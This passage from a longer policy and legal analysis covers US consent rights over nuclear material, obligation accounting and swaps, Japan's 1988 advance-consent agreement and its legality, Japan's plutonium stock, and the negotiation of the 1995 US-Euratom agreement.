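
The 2025 request was for reprocessing, so it had to go through the stricter track, which includes a report to the two congressional committees. The acting head of NNSA signed it, whereas office directors had signed the other two. The 4 kilograms of plutonium are half the IAEA's planning figure for a first bomb. Orano will own whatever it recovers, and the plutonium is to go into fuel for civilian power plants in France or elsewhere in the European Union. La Hague separates roughly ten tonnes of plutonium a year, so this shipment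 would add about 0.04 percent to a year's output. That makes the "significant increase" test easy to pass.

### What the notices leave out

Approvals cover anything from laboratory quantities to thousands of tonnes. A July 2020 Federal Register notice describes a retransfer of 5,250 tonnes of natural uranium from Canada to the Netherlands for enrichment, 35 times the amount in the 2003 notice. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2022), the approval signed in September 2022, covers two shipments of 640 tonnes each, one to the Netherlands and one to Germany. A December 2022 Federal Register notice permits changes to the form of several small lots of material, one of which contains 143.8 grams of plutonium.

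The notices use standard wording, and officials sometimes sign more than one on the same day. They seem to be rare now. The frtracker.app list of NNSA notices, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, includes only one subsequent arrangement between August 2024 and November 2025, though it may miss any that the Energy Department filed under its own name alone.

There can be a lot of trade even when there are few notices. The Energy Department can approve a whole class of shipments at once, as it proposed to do for Canada's retransfers of unirradiated uranium in its *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2020). Retransfers that the Commission foresaw in an export licence produce no notice.

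Section 131 requires the Department of Energy to publish a notice in the Federal Register only when it proposes to approve a request. The department need not publish refusals, or requests that companies withdrew after officials warned they would fail. Nobody can therefore calculate an approval rate from the notices, or tell how many shipments companies never proposed because they expected a refusal.

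The three notices in the table also omit the date of the request, the views of the other agencies and the reasons for the finding. In the 2025 notice, the department repeats the statutory test on proliferation risk but doesn't mention timely warning. The department's reasons belong in the report to the committees.

### Tracking material after it is mixed

Once an enrichment plant has mixed the Canadian uranium with other customers' uranium, the obligations exist only in the accounts. The World Nuclear Association's *Swaps in the International Nuclear Fuel Market* (2015), a report by the industry's trade body, compares the plant to a bank, which does not return the same notes a customer deposited.

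If the batches have different enrichments, dividing the obligations by weight would give the wrong answer. The usual method is to divide them by the amount of uranium-235. Suppose a plant blends 10 tonnes of US-obligated uranium enriched to 5 percent with 10 tonnes of unobligated uranium enriched to 3 percent:

US-obligated share = 500 kg of uranium-235 ÷ (500 kg + 300 kg) = 62.5 percent

US conditions then apply to 12.5 of the 20 blended tonnes, although the United States supplied only 10. Dividing the blend by weight would have left some of the more valuable uranium-235 outside US consent rights.

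National authorities keep these accounts, and Euratom keeps them for the whole European Union. The IAEA does not enforce the obligations, so each supplier has to rely on its partner's accounts to know how much material is subject to the supplier's conditions.

#### Codes and the American database

Accountants record obligations as codes. According to Martyn's *Foreign Obligations* (2013), a presentation on how facilities track them, Euratom's accounts use the letter T for uranium that carries Australian, American and Euratom obligations. When that uranium enters the United States, it gets the American code 91, which covers only Australia and Euratom, presumably because the United States does not need to track an obligation to itself. Japan uses separate codes for material that it received under its 1968 and 1988 agreements with the United States.

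The United States keeps its accounts in the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS), a database whose reporting rules are in NNSA's *Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS) Users Guide* (2022). The database mainly covers material inside the United States, where the obligations are owed to other countries. Its staff also record the notifications that partner governments send about transfers and retransfers, and match them to reported shipments. Government auditors have examined the separate question of how well the United States can track its own obligated material abroad.

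The codes have become more complicated over time, and "Too many codes" is the first item on Martyn's list of practical problems. According to Hembree and Myers's *Obligations Accounting* (2013), the database began tracking foreign material in 1979 with an eight-character code that had no place for obligations arising from equipment. A simpler system replaced it in October 2003. Since then, the list has grown to include combinations such as code 77 in the NRC's *Foreign Obligation Codes*, which stands for Australia, Canada, Euratom, Japan and a particular centrifuge enrichment plant.

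According to Hembree and Myers, the database showed 156 tonnes of plutonium under Canadian obligations and 109 tonnes under Euratom obligations at the end of 2012. These figures can overlap because the same kilogram may carry both obligations.

### Swapping obligations

*Process for Obligation Exchanges/Swapping*, by Hembree and Beacom, gives an example in which one plant holds 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, containing 20 kilograms of uranium-235, under an Australian obligation. A second plant has at least as much unobligated uranium of the same enrichment and chemical form. To swap the obligation, the first plant reports the exchange to the database with the code X, and the second accepts it with the code Y. Australia's conditions then apply to 500 kilograms at the second plant and no longer apply to the first plant's uranium.

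Companies use swaps to avoid transport and simplify their accounts. Reprocessing plants, for example, ask for fuel assemblies that carry only one set of obligations. Under US rules, officials generally approve a swap if they would have allowed the physical shipment. The database shows an error for any swap involving a foreign facility until the Commission or the Energy Department has approved it.

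Swaps within the United States or within the European Union are common, and the United States, Canada and Australia have agreed to them in advance. Swaps between jurisdictions are very rare and need the consent of the authorities in both places and of every government whose obligations are involved. The American criterion is that a swap should not "facilitate a transaction of proliferation concern". The World Nuclear Association complains that this is too vague to plan around and that the procedure is slow. It argues that easier swaps would not weaken non-proliferation, because the amount of material under each supplier's control stays the same.

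In 1988, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that Euratom and the nuclear company Nukem had swapped safeguards labels to avoid asking Australia before enriching Australian uranium above 20 percent. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges*, a committee's account of the affair, the responsible minister replied that the highly enriched uranium was under American safeguards after an exchange, and that an equivalent amount remained under Australian safeguards. Friends of the Earth Sydney objected that Australian atoms could still end up in French or British weapons. The committee wanted much more evidence before it would call this accounting method a loophole.

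The minister's reply is consistent with the rules but does not fully answer the allegation. A swap keeps the same quantity of material under a supplier's control but lets the holder choose which material that is. If one supplier's conditions are stricter than others', a company can move them to uranium it has no plans to enrich further. A utility with two similar stocks of spent fuel could likewise put the American obligation on the fuel it plans to store and reprocess the rest without asking the United States, even though the United States would still control as much plutonium as before.

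## How did Japan obtain consent for decades in advance?

Until 1988, Japan had to get separate US approval for each shipment of spent fuel and each batch of reprocessing. A new 123 agreement, in force since 17 July 1988, kept the requirement for approval, but a companion document, the implementing agreement, gave that approval in advance for thirty years. It covered a list of plants, to which others could be added, including ones Japan had not yet built. Lawyers at GAO concluded that this advance approval violated the Atomic Energy Act, but Congress allowed the agreement to take effect.

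### Asking every time

A dispute over the reprocessing plant at Tokai Mura, north-east of Tokyo, showed Japan how exposed it was to US consent rights. Japan had built the plant with French technology and was ready to start it in 1977, just as President Carter was turning against plutonium fuel. Most of the spent fuel meant for the plant was US-obligated. Under the 1968 agreement between the two countries, both governments had to determine that safeguards could be effectively applied before this fuel was reprocessed, so the United States could keep the plant idle by withholding its determination. American negotiators pressed Japan to change the process so that the plant would never produce pure plutonium. The settlement of September 1977 let the plant run largely as designed, but only for two years and 99 tonnes of fuel. Japan also agreed to postpone building a facility to convert the plutonium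 solution into oxide.

Congress disliked agreements like the 1968 one because they gave the United States too little control. GAO's *B-219816* (1988), a legal opinion, quotes a House committee's complaint that the US veto over reprocessing was clear in some agreements, absent in others, and dependent on a vague finding about safeguards in still others. The 1978 Act therefore required clear consent rights in new agreements and required the President to renegotiate the old ones. The push to renegotiate gave Japan a strong bargaining position, because its existing agreement ran until 2003 and it could refuse stricter terms for years unless it got something in return.

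In the meantime, Japan had to keep asking for consent, starting with the August 1978 request to send spent fuel to Britain. It isn't obvious that this did Japan much practical harm. Milhollin, a law professor and a leading critic of the new agreement, pointed out to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the United States had granted every Japanese request to use plutonium, and had approved some in batches for Japan's convenience (*Testimony*, 1988). Milhollin also described one useful delay. In the early 1980s, Japan tried to ship 250 kilograms of plutonium home from France through the Strait of Malacca, on a freighter with one or two guards. The United States withheld its consent until Japanese, French and American warships were available to escort the freighter.

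But Japan worried about future requests. A utility that signs a reprocessing contract or a government that builds a breeder reactor commits money for decades, and one president's approvals do not bind the next. Carter had announced his new policy only months before Tokai was due to start. By Milhollin's figures, the United States controlled more than 80 percent of Japan's plutonium, so Japan could not easily build a large programme around material from elsewhere.

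### From shipments to programmes

President Reagan changed course within six months of taking office. In July 1981 he announced that the United States would not hinder civil reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where it posed no proliferation risk, according to *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, a critical legal history (Greenberg, 2019). The State Department followed in June 1982 with long-term approvals for "specific, carefully defined programs", and by September the administration was offering them to Japan and the Euratom countries.

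Sweden and Norway obtained advance consent in 1984, before Japan did, and Finland followed in 1985. Each country's agreement allowed it to send spent fuel to the British plant at Sellafield or the French plant at La Hague for thirty years without further US approval. The Swedish terms, which GAO describes as typical, required Sweden to keep records and notify the United States of every shipment. Sweden still needed US agreement to use the separated plutonium or move it anywhere, including back to Sweden.

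These agreements therefore gave advance consent only for work in two countries that already had nuclear weapons. Japan wanted consent to reprocess at home, bring plutonium back from Europe and use it in its own reactors.

### What the 1988 agreement allows

Japan may reprocess US-obligated material "if the parties agree", under Article 5 of the agreement as the U.S. House of Representatives printed it. Articles 3 and 4 put similar conditions on storing plutonium and sending material abroad. The wording follows the guarantees that Section 123 requires. Article 11 requires both governments to make separate arrangements that meet these conditions on a "long-term, predictable and reliable basis". The implementing agreement is that arrangement, and the United States gives its consent in the first article.

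The consent depends on four lists of facilities, which GAO describes in its opinion on the Japanese agreement:

| List | Facilities at the start | What Japan may do without asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 1 | The reprocessing plant and related facilities at Tokai Mura, plus Sellafield and La Hague | Reprocess, alter and store material, and send spent fuel there from any facility in Annexes 1 to 3 |
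| Annex 2 | Other places with separated plutonium, including the experimental reactors Fugen and Joyo | Store plutonium |
| Annex 3 | Ordinary power reactors | Send spent fuel to the plants in Annex 1 |
| Annex 4 | Japanese facilities planned or under construction | Nothing, until the facility moves to Annex 1 or 2 |

The main approvals apply only if the recovered plutonium is, or will be, in a facility on the first two lists or in an approved laboratory, unless both governments agree to an exception in writing. Each approved laboratory has small annual allowances, such as reprocessing material containing up to 500 grams of plutonium and storing up to about five kilograms. Japan may also send fresh low-enriched uranium to countries that both governments have named, provided nobody there enriches it to the level US law treats as highly enriched.

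In the minutes attached to the agreement, the United States also promised to do what was necessary and feasible to keep Japan reliably supplied with nuclear fuel. Both governments promised not to use their rights to gain commercial advantage or to interfere with the other's nuclear policy. This makes it hard for an American official to refuse a request just because Washington thinks plutonium fuel is a bad idea, which was roughly Carter's position.

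Most of the rights apply to both countries. Zech (1988), writing to Congress as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, objected that Japan could in some circumstances demand plutonium produced in American plants that used Japanese components. The Commission saw no non-proliferation purpose in a nuclear-weapon state giving plutonium to a country without nuclear weapons, however unlikely that was. It also doubted that it had the authority to make American companies track the components.

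#### How Japan adds a plant

To move a plant from Annex 4 to one of the working lists, Japan sends a written notice. The notice gives the plant's owner, location and capacity, the type of material and activity, and the date the material will arrive. Japan must also state that it has agreed on a safeguards arrangement with the IAEA and will maintain physical protection. The United States has 30 days to reply and may only acknowledge receiving the notice.

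Washington therefore has no veto at this stage. It exercises control earlier, when the two governments agree on a "safeguards concept", a paper describing how inspectors should monitor a given type of facility. When Japan adds a new reprocessing or fuel plant to Annex 1, it must affirm that the IAEA's arrangement follows the relevant concept or matches the arrangement at a similar plant already on the list. The United States would still have to agree to any plant of a type that no concept covers, and to any additional plant outside Japan.

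The control this leaves depends on how demanding the concepts are, and the Commission thought they were too vague. Zech noted that they contained no numerical standards for judging safeguards. The Commission understood that the inspectors' goal at a large reprocessing plant might allow for more than a hundred kilograms of plutonium a year, or about a dozen bombs by the IAEA's planning figure. One technique in the concepts, which tracks plutonium almost continuously as it moves through the plant, had not yet been shown to work well enough. The Commission would have preferred either firm numbers or a US right to approve each plant's safeguards.

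### How the United States could take its consent back

The United States can suspend its consent, in whole or in part, to prevent a significant increase in proliferation risk or in the threat to its own security. The implementing agreement lists possible grounds for suspension, such as a Japanese withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or a material breach of the treaty, of IAEA safeguards or of the agreement with the United States. It limits suspension to "the most extreme circumstances of exceptional concern" and reserves the decision for the highest levels of government.

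Before suspending consent, American officials must consult Japan about the facts and whether suspension is necessary. They must consider the economic effects, suspend as little as possible for as short a time as possible, and keep the decision under constant review. During a suspension, the two governments can still approve activities one at a time, so in effect Japan goes back to the old system.

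Sweden's advance consent was easier to withdraw than Japan's, because either government could end the consent if it "considers" that exceptional circumstances require this. The United States thus gave Japan consent for much more sensitive activities but kept a weaker right to withdraw it.

Milhollin slightly overstated his case when he argued that the right to suspend had no legal significance because international law would let the United States respond to a serious breach anyway. Breaches are only examples of the grounds for suspension, and leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty is not itself a breach, since the treaty permits withdrawal. But he was right that the United States now has to justify stopping Japan, as it does under the British agreement. Japan could treat an unjustified suspension as an American breach, and Article 12 would then let Japan end the agreement and demand back what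 it had supplied.

### Planes, then ships

Plutonium separated in Europe may return to Japan in shipments of two kilograms or more. Before each shipment, Japan must send a notice describing its security measures and stating that they follow the transport guidelines in Annex 5. Smaller shipments need separate approval. The minimum probably encourages Japan to use a few heavily guarded shipments, since the agreement's strictest level of physical protection also begins at two kilograms.

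In May 1988, when Japan's parliament ratified the agreement, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) described the original plan to airlift 25 tons of plutonium over twenty years, flying non-stop over the North Pole to stay out of US airspace. The plutonium would travel in casks designed to survive a crash. The casks failed their crash tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Risking Nuclear Proliferation*, a critical opinion piece from that September.

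The administration decided to send the plutonium by sea instead. It submitted the change to Congress on 20 September under a procedure that allowed 15 days for review, according to an October item in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Members had studied the agreement for months on the understanding that the plutonium would go by air. Several members objected to the change, and Representative Howard Wolpe called it a prescription for "a national security disaster". The arrangement took effect in October, and Kerr and Nikitin note that it too gave consent for thirty years.

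The first large shipment under these terms left Cherbourg in November 1992 on the *Akatsuki Maru*. The ship sailed 30,000 kilometres without stopping, round the Cape of Good Hope and through the Tasman Sea, according to Ito's *Sea Transport of Plutonium by the Akatsuki Maru*, a paper from the Japanese organisation that ran the voyage. The ship reached Tokai in January 1993 with 1.7 tonnes of plutonium oxide. GAO reported that an armed vessel escorted it.

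Although Japan already had consent in principle, the United States still had a say in how the voyage was run. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan’s Energy Future Linked to Risky Cargo*, published in February 1992, reported that Japan had to clear its transport arrangements with the US government that spring. Officials evidently gave the plan more than a quick check.

### Was it legal?

The dispute was about what "prior approval" means. Section 123 requires a partner to promise not to reprocess without prior approval. The administration thought it could give that approval on the same day it obtained the promise.

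Greenberg argues that approval must come after the agreement. If a government can promise to ask for approval and receive it for thirty years in the same package, he writes, it is no more restricted than one that never promised to ask. He also relies on the wording of Section 131, which governs arrangements that are "subsequent" and made "under" an agreement. The section calls for comparing the added risk with the risk "at the time that approval is requested", and Greenberg thinks nobody can do that for reprocessing twenty years away. The earlier law had allowed retransfers "as specified in the agreement", and Congress's deletion of those words in 1978 also supports his argument.

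GAO considered the question in two opinions that are easy to confuse. It sent the first, B-219816, to Senator John Glenn on 28 January 1988. It covers the agreements with Sweden, Norway and Finland, and two earlier approvals for Japan and Switzerland to receive plutonium from France. GAO sent the second, B-230201, to Dante Fascell, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, on 29 February 1988. This one covers the new agreement with Japan.

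In both opinions, GAO rejected the argument that advance approval is always illegal. It agreed that Congress had expected officials to decide on limited amounts of material over limited periods. But it found nothing in the Act that requires a separate review of each request or specifies which document must contain the approval. An administration can therefore put advance approvals in a 123 agreement, provided it satisfies both Section 123 and Section 131. If Section 131 did not apply, officials could avoid its timely-warning test by moving an approval into the agreement.

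On this basis, GAO found the three Nordic agreements permissible. Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, and they could not send the plutonium to Sweden, Norway or Finland without another US decision.

GAO found that the Japanese agreement failed the requirements of both sections. The approvals covered reprocessing and plutonium in a country without nuclear weapons, at plants that had not been built. Over thirty years, Japan's technical abilities, the quality of safeguards and relations between the two countries might all change, so nobody could say with confidence that the United States would always have timely warning of a diversion. GAO also objected that Congress and the public would no longer hear about individual decisions. It suggested writing the conditions for reprocessing into the agreement and then approving requests quickly under Section 131 as they arrived.

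#### The executive branch's reply

Officials replied that there was "no substantive difference" between promising to approve reprocessing under certain conditions and approving it for as long as those conditions hold. GAO answered that the difference lies in who checks the conditions. Separate approvals require the Energy Department to make a finding, publish it and report to Congress before the reprocessing starts, whereas an advance approval lets the executive branch decide privately whether anything has gone wrong.

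Officials also pointed out that Congress gets up to 90 days to review an agreement but only 15 for a reprocessing approval. GAO was not persuaded, because those 90 days would be Congress's only review in thirty years.

On timely warning, the Departments of State and Energy acknowledged that Japan already had enough material for a bomb and most of the necessary technology. But they argued that to build one, Japan would have to reassign key scientists and obtain special equipment it did not make. They said these steps, along with IAEA inspections and changes in Japanese politics, would give the United States plenty of chances to notice.

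The history of the 1978 Act gives this argument some support. As GAO recounts, an early version of the bill made timely warning an absolute requirement, and the House committee thought ordinary reprocessing could not meet it. The administration objected, and Congress made timely warning the most important of several factors instead. A Senate report accepted that officials might approve a request "even though timely warning is not present", if the other factors were strong enough. GAO agreed that political evidence could count if it would help American intelligence foresee a diversion. But officials also had to estimate how quickly the country could build a weapon, and GAO criticised the Energy Department's reports on the earlier Japanese and Swiss shipments for omitting this estimate.

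Milhollin thought the political evidence was irrelevant. He argued that if Japan broke its alliance with the United States or became less democratic, Washington would notice but would have no right under the agreement to act until Japan diverted plutonium. His argument is good for slower political changes, but weaker when the warning sign is a withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the suspension clause covers.

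GAO had the stronger argument about time. Trust in an ally can make up for a short warning in the present, and Japan was about as trustworthy a partner as the United States had, but that trust couldn't support a finding about a plant that would open in 2010. GAO's case was weaker for existing plants, because it applied the strict version of the risk test to the whole agreement without discussing the looser duty that applied to older plants.

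The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opposed the agreement but agreed with the executive branch that it was legal. Zech told Congress that the agreement met all the statutory requirements, although the Commission thought the consent for future plants was unwise.

### What Congress did

The legal question mattered because an ordinary agreement would take effect unless Congress passed a law to stop it, whereas an exempted one would fail unless both chambers voted for it. In his message to Congress of 9 November 1987, Reagan stated that the Japanese agreement met every requirement and needed no exemption (Reagan Library, 1987).

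Majorities of both foreign affairs committees disagreed. In December 1987 they wrote to Reagan asking him to renegotiate the agreement or resubmit it with an exemption, and he did neither. GAO thought that Congress had expected a president to comply with such a request but had not required it. The Secretary of Defense also opposed the agreement. According to Science for Peace's *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Terrorism*, a campaigning account, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 15 to 3 to reject it.

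The full Senate did not follow its committee, and on 21 March 1988 it rejected a resolution to block the agreement by 53 votes to 30 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 486*). Critics would have needed a majority in both chambers, and then two-thirds of each to override a veto, so they were far from stopping it. It is harder to guess what would have happened if the agreement had needed both chambers' approval.

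Senator Alan Cranston, two members of the House and six public interest groups had already sued over the advance consents for Sweden and Norway. In 1985 a federal judge dismissed the case as a political question, without deciding whether the consents were lawful, and nobody appealed.

Greenberg thinks the policy conflicts with the Act, but he concluded in 2019 that a new challenge would almost certainly fail. Judges tended to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and Congress had accepted the policy for decades, including in a 1996 agreement that gave Euratom even broader consent. The Supreme Court ended that form of deference in 2024, so the first reason no longer holds. Congress's long acceptance of the policy and the 1985 ruling still count against a challenge.

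### What happened to the plutonium

Milhollin predicted in 1988 that Japan would separate about 40 tons of plutonium by 1995 and possibly more than 80 by 2000, but would need only about 10. His figures were too high, but Japan did build up a surplus. By 2018 it had 47 tons, most of it in Britain and France (Associated Press, 2018). Much of it was meant for the Monju breeder reactor, which hardly ever ran and which Japan has since scrapped. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan was slow to restart the ordinary reactors that could burn plutonium. Only four had approval to do so in 2018, and together they could use just over one ton a year.

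The agreement gave the United States no easy way to respond to Japan's plutonium surplus. Owning too much plutonium isn't a breach, and a surplus that builds up slowly in a friendly country is hardly an extreme circumstance. Under case-by-case consent, American officials could have asked Japan what the next batch was for and refused if the answer was poor. They might well have approved the request anyway, given how they had treated earlier ones.

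#### The end of the thirty years

The United States gained more leverage when the agreement's first thirty years ended on 17 July 2018, because either side has since been able to end it with six months' notice. Neither government asked to renegotiate, so the agreement continued automatically, and it was still in force in September 2026.

If the agreement ended, the United States would keep its consent rights over material Japan already has. The advance consent would apparently lapse, because the implementing agreement lasts only as long as the main one, and Japan would have to request consent each time. But Article 11 also survives termination, so Japan could argue that the United States still owed it a long-term arrangement.

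As the agreement rolled over, Japan promised to reduce its plutonium stock. Two weeks later, on 31 July 2018, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy to reduce the stock and keep it from exceeding its level at the time, about 47 tonnes. The government would approve reprocessing only in amounts that reactors could use.

There is fairly good evidence that US pressure contributed to this. The Associated Press reported that Japan made the pledge to address Washington's concern, while the United States wanted North Korea to give up its own nuclear material. Taro Kono, the foreign minister, told reporters that Japan had to cut the stock to keep the agreement stable. He had little reason to link the two unless he thought the agreement might otherwise be at risk.

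Japan might have acted even without the pressure. It had an official policy of holding no surplus plutonium long before 2018, and other governments had criticised its stock. The pledge was also easy to make at the time, because Japan's main reprocessing plant was not yet operating.

The stock has fallen slowly since then. By the government's count, it was about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2024, roughly three tonnes less than in 2018. Almost 36 of the 44.4 tonnes were in Britain and France.

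The pledge will be harder to keep if the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, goes into full operation. Construction began in 1993, and the plant was supposed to be finished in 1997. In August 2024 its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, announced the 27th delay, moving the target to the financial year ending in March 2027. The plant is designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield about 8 tonnes of plutonium. If reactors still burned only about one tonne a year, the stock would pass its 2018 level within the first year at full capacity. To keep its pledge, Japan would have to run the plant far below capacity or use plutonium fuel in many more reactors.

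## Why did Euratom resist US consent, and what did it accept?

Japan's 1988 agreement loosened a control that the United States already had. The countries of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) started from a stronger position, because their agreement gave the United States no right to refuse reprocessing inside the Community. In 1978 Congress told the President to negotiate for that right. Euratom resisted until 1995, then accepted it on condition that the United States immediately approved Europe's existing programmes for at least thirty years.

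### A common market for nuclear material

Six countries founded Euratom by treaty in 1957. GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996), a legal review written for members of Congress, lists Euratom's aims as developing nuclear energy, securing a regular supply of fuel and making sure nobody diverted nuclear material from its intended use. The treaty removed customs duties and quotas on nuclear material traded between members. It also gave Euratom its own inspectors, who check civil plants in every member state, including the states with nuclear weapons.

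Fuel crosses borders constantly in this market. In the 1990s a German utility could send spent fuel to La Hague in France, have the plutonium made into new fuel at Dessel in Belgium, and load that fuel into a reactor at home. Under separate 123 agreements for each country, all three shipments would have been retransfers needing US consent. Washington could also have given French companies better terms than German ones, which would have split the market the treaty was meant to create.

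The United States therefore treats Euratom as a single party. GAO explains that a shipment between two member states is not a retransfer under US law, and only material leaving the Community needs consent. So a member without nuclear weapons can receive separated plutonium from another member without US consent.

### What the old agreements left out

The first US-Euratom agreement took effect in 1958, and a second followed in 1960. Under them, Europe built much of its nuclear industry with American fuel, technology and reactor licences. The United States could approve or refuse exports of American material from the Community case by case, but it had no consent right over reprocessing within the Community and no right to suspend the agreements. Euratom didn't have to report when American material moved between member states or when a plant changed the material's form.

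The 1978 Act banned fuel exports to partners that had not accepted US control over reprocessing. Applied strictly, the ban would have cut off most of Western Europe, so Congress allowed exports to Euratom to continue until 10 March 1980, provided that Euratom agreed to negotiate. After that date the President could extend the exception for a year at a time, but each time he had to find that ending cooperation would seriously harm American non-proliferation objectives or otherwise jeopardise the common defense.

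### Sixteen waivers

Euratom agreed to talk in July 1978 but got the main subject postponed. Carter (1980) explained in *Exports of Nuclear Fuels*, a letter to the leaders of Congress, that the talks would leave out anything under study in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation until that study was finished. The evaluation was a large review of the proliferation risks of different fuel technologies, including reprocessing. The two sides had met only twice by the time Carter signed the first waiver.

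Presidents Carter, Reagan, Bush and Clinton signed sixteen waivers, one a year from 1980 to 1995. In a message to Congress, The White House (1995) listed the dates of 21 rounds of talks held between November 1978 and September 1991, before formal negotiations began in 1992. Twice in the early 1980s, nearly two years passed between rounds.

The official reasons for the waivers hardly changed. Bush in 1990 and Clinton in 1995 used almost the same sentence, warning that disrupting cooperation would "eliminate any chance of progress" in the talks. They were using the talks to justify waiving the requirement that the talks were supposed to satisfy. Euratom lost nothing by waiting, because the law set no limit on the number of waivers and nobody seriously expected a president to refuse one. Still, the presidents may have been right that cutting off close allies would do more harm than good.

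The expiry of the 1960 agreement on 31 December 1995 finally changed the position. A waiver set aside one condition for an export licence but could not replace the agreement. Clinton's last waiver therefore ran only to the end of that year, after which American companies could not sell reactors or fuel to Euratom countries without a new agreement.

### What each side could threaten

The best account of the bargaining is the European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995). The Commission, which negotiated for Euratom, wrote it to persuade the member governments to approve the agreement, so it had a reason to make its concessions look small.

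According to the Commission, the Americans wanted to confirm the rights they believed they had from earlier exports and to bring the agreement into line with the 1978 Act. The Europeans feared that US consent rights would expand unpredictably over material already in Europe. Companies that plan reprocessing plants decades ahead would depend on a law that Congress could change at any time. GAO reported that Euratom's members saw strict application of the Act as an intrusion into sovereign decisions, and that delays in American case-by-case approvals had apparently made these fears worse.

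The two sides also argued about how far American obligations should extend. The United States wanted ordinary operations, such as running a power reactor, to bring non-American items under its conditions. By the Commission's account, the United States finally conceded that nothing would change in practice. The *Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1995) defines "equipment" as a complete reactor, plus anything both sides later agree to add. An American coolant pump would therefore not by itself bring a European reactor's plutonium under the agreement, though it might under the later British one.

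The Commission estimated that if the old agreement lapsed for many years, European companies could lose reprocessing and other fuel business worth up to 10 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor). American companies might lose a similar amount. Much of the American leverage came through other countries, because Japan and Switzerland could not send US-obligated spent fuel to European plants during a lapse.

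This threat was getting weaker because most of the foreign spent fuel had already arrived and Europe needed American supplies less each year. The Commission thought a short lapse would do no major damage. It put the plutonium in the European Union in 1994 at 341 tonnes, of which about 31 percent, or 106 tonnes, was US-obligated. Washington could refuse to send more fuel, but it could not easily get control of the material already in Europe.

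Early in 1994 the Commission asked the United States for a waiver, which probably meant exempting the new agreement from the consent requirements. Both chambers of Congress would have had to approve such an exemption. Warren Christopher, the Secretary of State, refused in June but promised flexibility. The negotiators then worked on improving an American offer of programmatic consent, and the two sides signed the agreement on 7 November 1995.

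Clinton sent the new agreement to Congress on 29 November, too late for the 90-day review to finish before the old one expired. No agreement was in force for just over three months. GAO reported that the lapse halted shipments of American material to Euratom from both the United States and Japan. Congress did not block the new agreement, which took effect on 12 April 1996.

### What Euratom may do

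#### Movement and ordinary use

Article 10 bars either side from using the agreement to impede the free movement of nuclear material and equipment within the Community. Several activities need no further approval, including enriching uranium up to 20 percent, using plutonium as reactor fuel, and storing or disposing of spent fuel. Enrichment above 20 percent requires written conditions, and the two sides must consult within 40 days of a request.

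The Euratom terms can extend to more countries without a new 123 agreement, because any country that joins the Community comes under them. Thirteen have joined since the 1995 agreement took effect. That agreement also replaced separate US agreements with Austria, Finland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. Under its 1984 terms, Sweden had needed US consent to bring its plutonium home from La Hague. Under the new agreement, this became a transfer within the Community and no longer needed US consent.

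#### Reprocessing and plutonium fuel

Euratom may reprocess US-obligated material, or alter its form, at the facilities listed in an annex. The original list had four reprocessing sites: La Hague and Marcoule in France, and Sellafield and Dounreay in Britain. La Hague could handle 1,600 tonnes of spent fuel a year and Sellafield 2,700. The list also included plants for making plutonium fuel in Belgium and Germany, neither of which has nuclear weapons.

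The United States received the same rights over European material in American plants, but it entered "None" in its list of reprocessing plants. The terms were formally reciprocal, but in practice the United States gave almost all the consent.

The two sides had to agree on what counted as altering material "in form or content", which Section 123 restricts without defining. R. Lennartz describes the dispute in *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 57* (Nuclear Energy Agency, 1996). American officials argued that the phrase covered any processing other than enrichment and reprocessing. The Commission thought it should cover only work that made material more useful for weapons. The agreed definition is close to the European view. It covers converting plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 and making fuel from them, but not taking fuel assemblies apart or dissolving irradiated samples for examination.

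To add a plant, Euratom sends the United States a notice giving the plant's name, type, location and capacity. The notice must confirm that Euratom safeguards and physical protection apply. If the IAEA is to inspect the plant, Euratom must also confirm that it has agreed suitable arrangements with the agency. The United States has 30 days to reply and can only acknowledge receipt. Lennartz points out that the United States cannot block the plant by withholding the acknowledgement.

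Japan adds plants in much the same way but must follow safeguards concepts agreed with the United States, which Euratom does not have to do. American officials can raise concerns about a planned facility in consultations, where it is to receive "the fullest possible consideration", but Euratom makes the decision.

#### Sending material outside Europe

The United States kept much more control over material leaving the Community, especially plutonium. The agreement divides retransfers into three groups:

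- **Low-enriched uranium, natural uranium and equipment.** Euratom may send these to any country on an American list without asking again, as long as nobody there uses them to produce highly enriched uranium. A listed country must have made effective non-proliferation commitments and have its own 123 agreement.
- **Spent fuel for storage or disposal.** This needs a separate American list, with stricter criteria that include the security implications of the transfer.
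- **Other material, including separated plutonium and spent fuel for reprocessing.** The same stricter criteria apply.

GAO noted that the two sides planned to exchange lists only for the first group, because nobody was proposing retransfers of the other kinds. To retransfer material to a country that isn't on a list, Euratom has to make a separate request, which the United States handles under Section 131.

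Under the agreed minute, which forms part of the agreement, when one side asks to make retransfers for the two sensitive groups, "the other Party" provides the list of permitted destinations. The United States therefore chooses where Euratom may send American-obligated plutonium. GAO seems to have misread this, because its review says Euratom would provide the list to the United States.

The United States may remove a country from its list after consulting Euratom, but not to gain a commercial advantage or to hinder peaceful nuclear programmes. Euratom already had advance consent to return Japanese plutonium under an exchange of notes from July 1988, and the new agreement extended this to plutonium in finished fuel. The United States also offered long-term consent for returning Swiss plutonium, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) recorded when it reviewed a new Swiss agreement. These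 promises protected the European plants' foreign business.

#### Storing plutonium

Any facility may store separated plutonium if it meets international guidelines on physical protection and appears on Euratom's list. Euratom can change the list by notifying the United States, which again only acknowledges the change. The list is confidential, though the executive branch promised to show it to the relevant committees of Congress.

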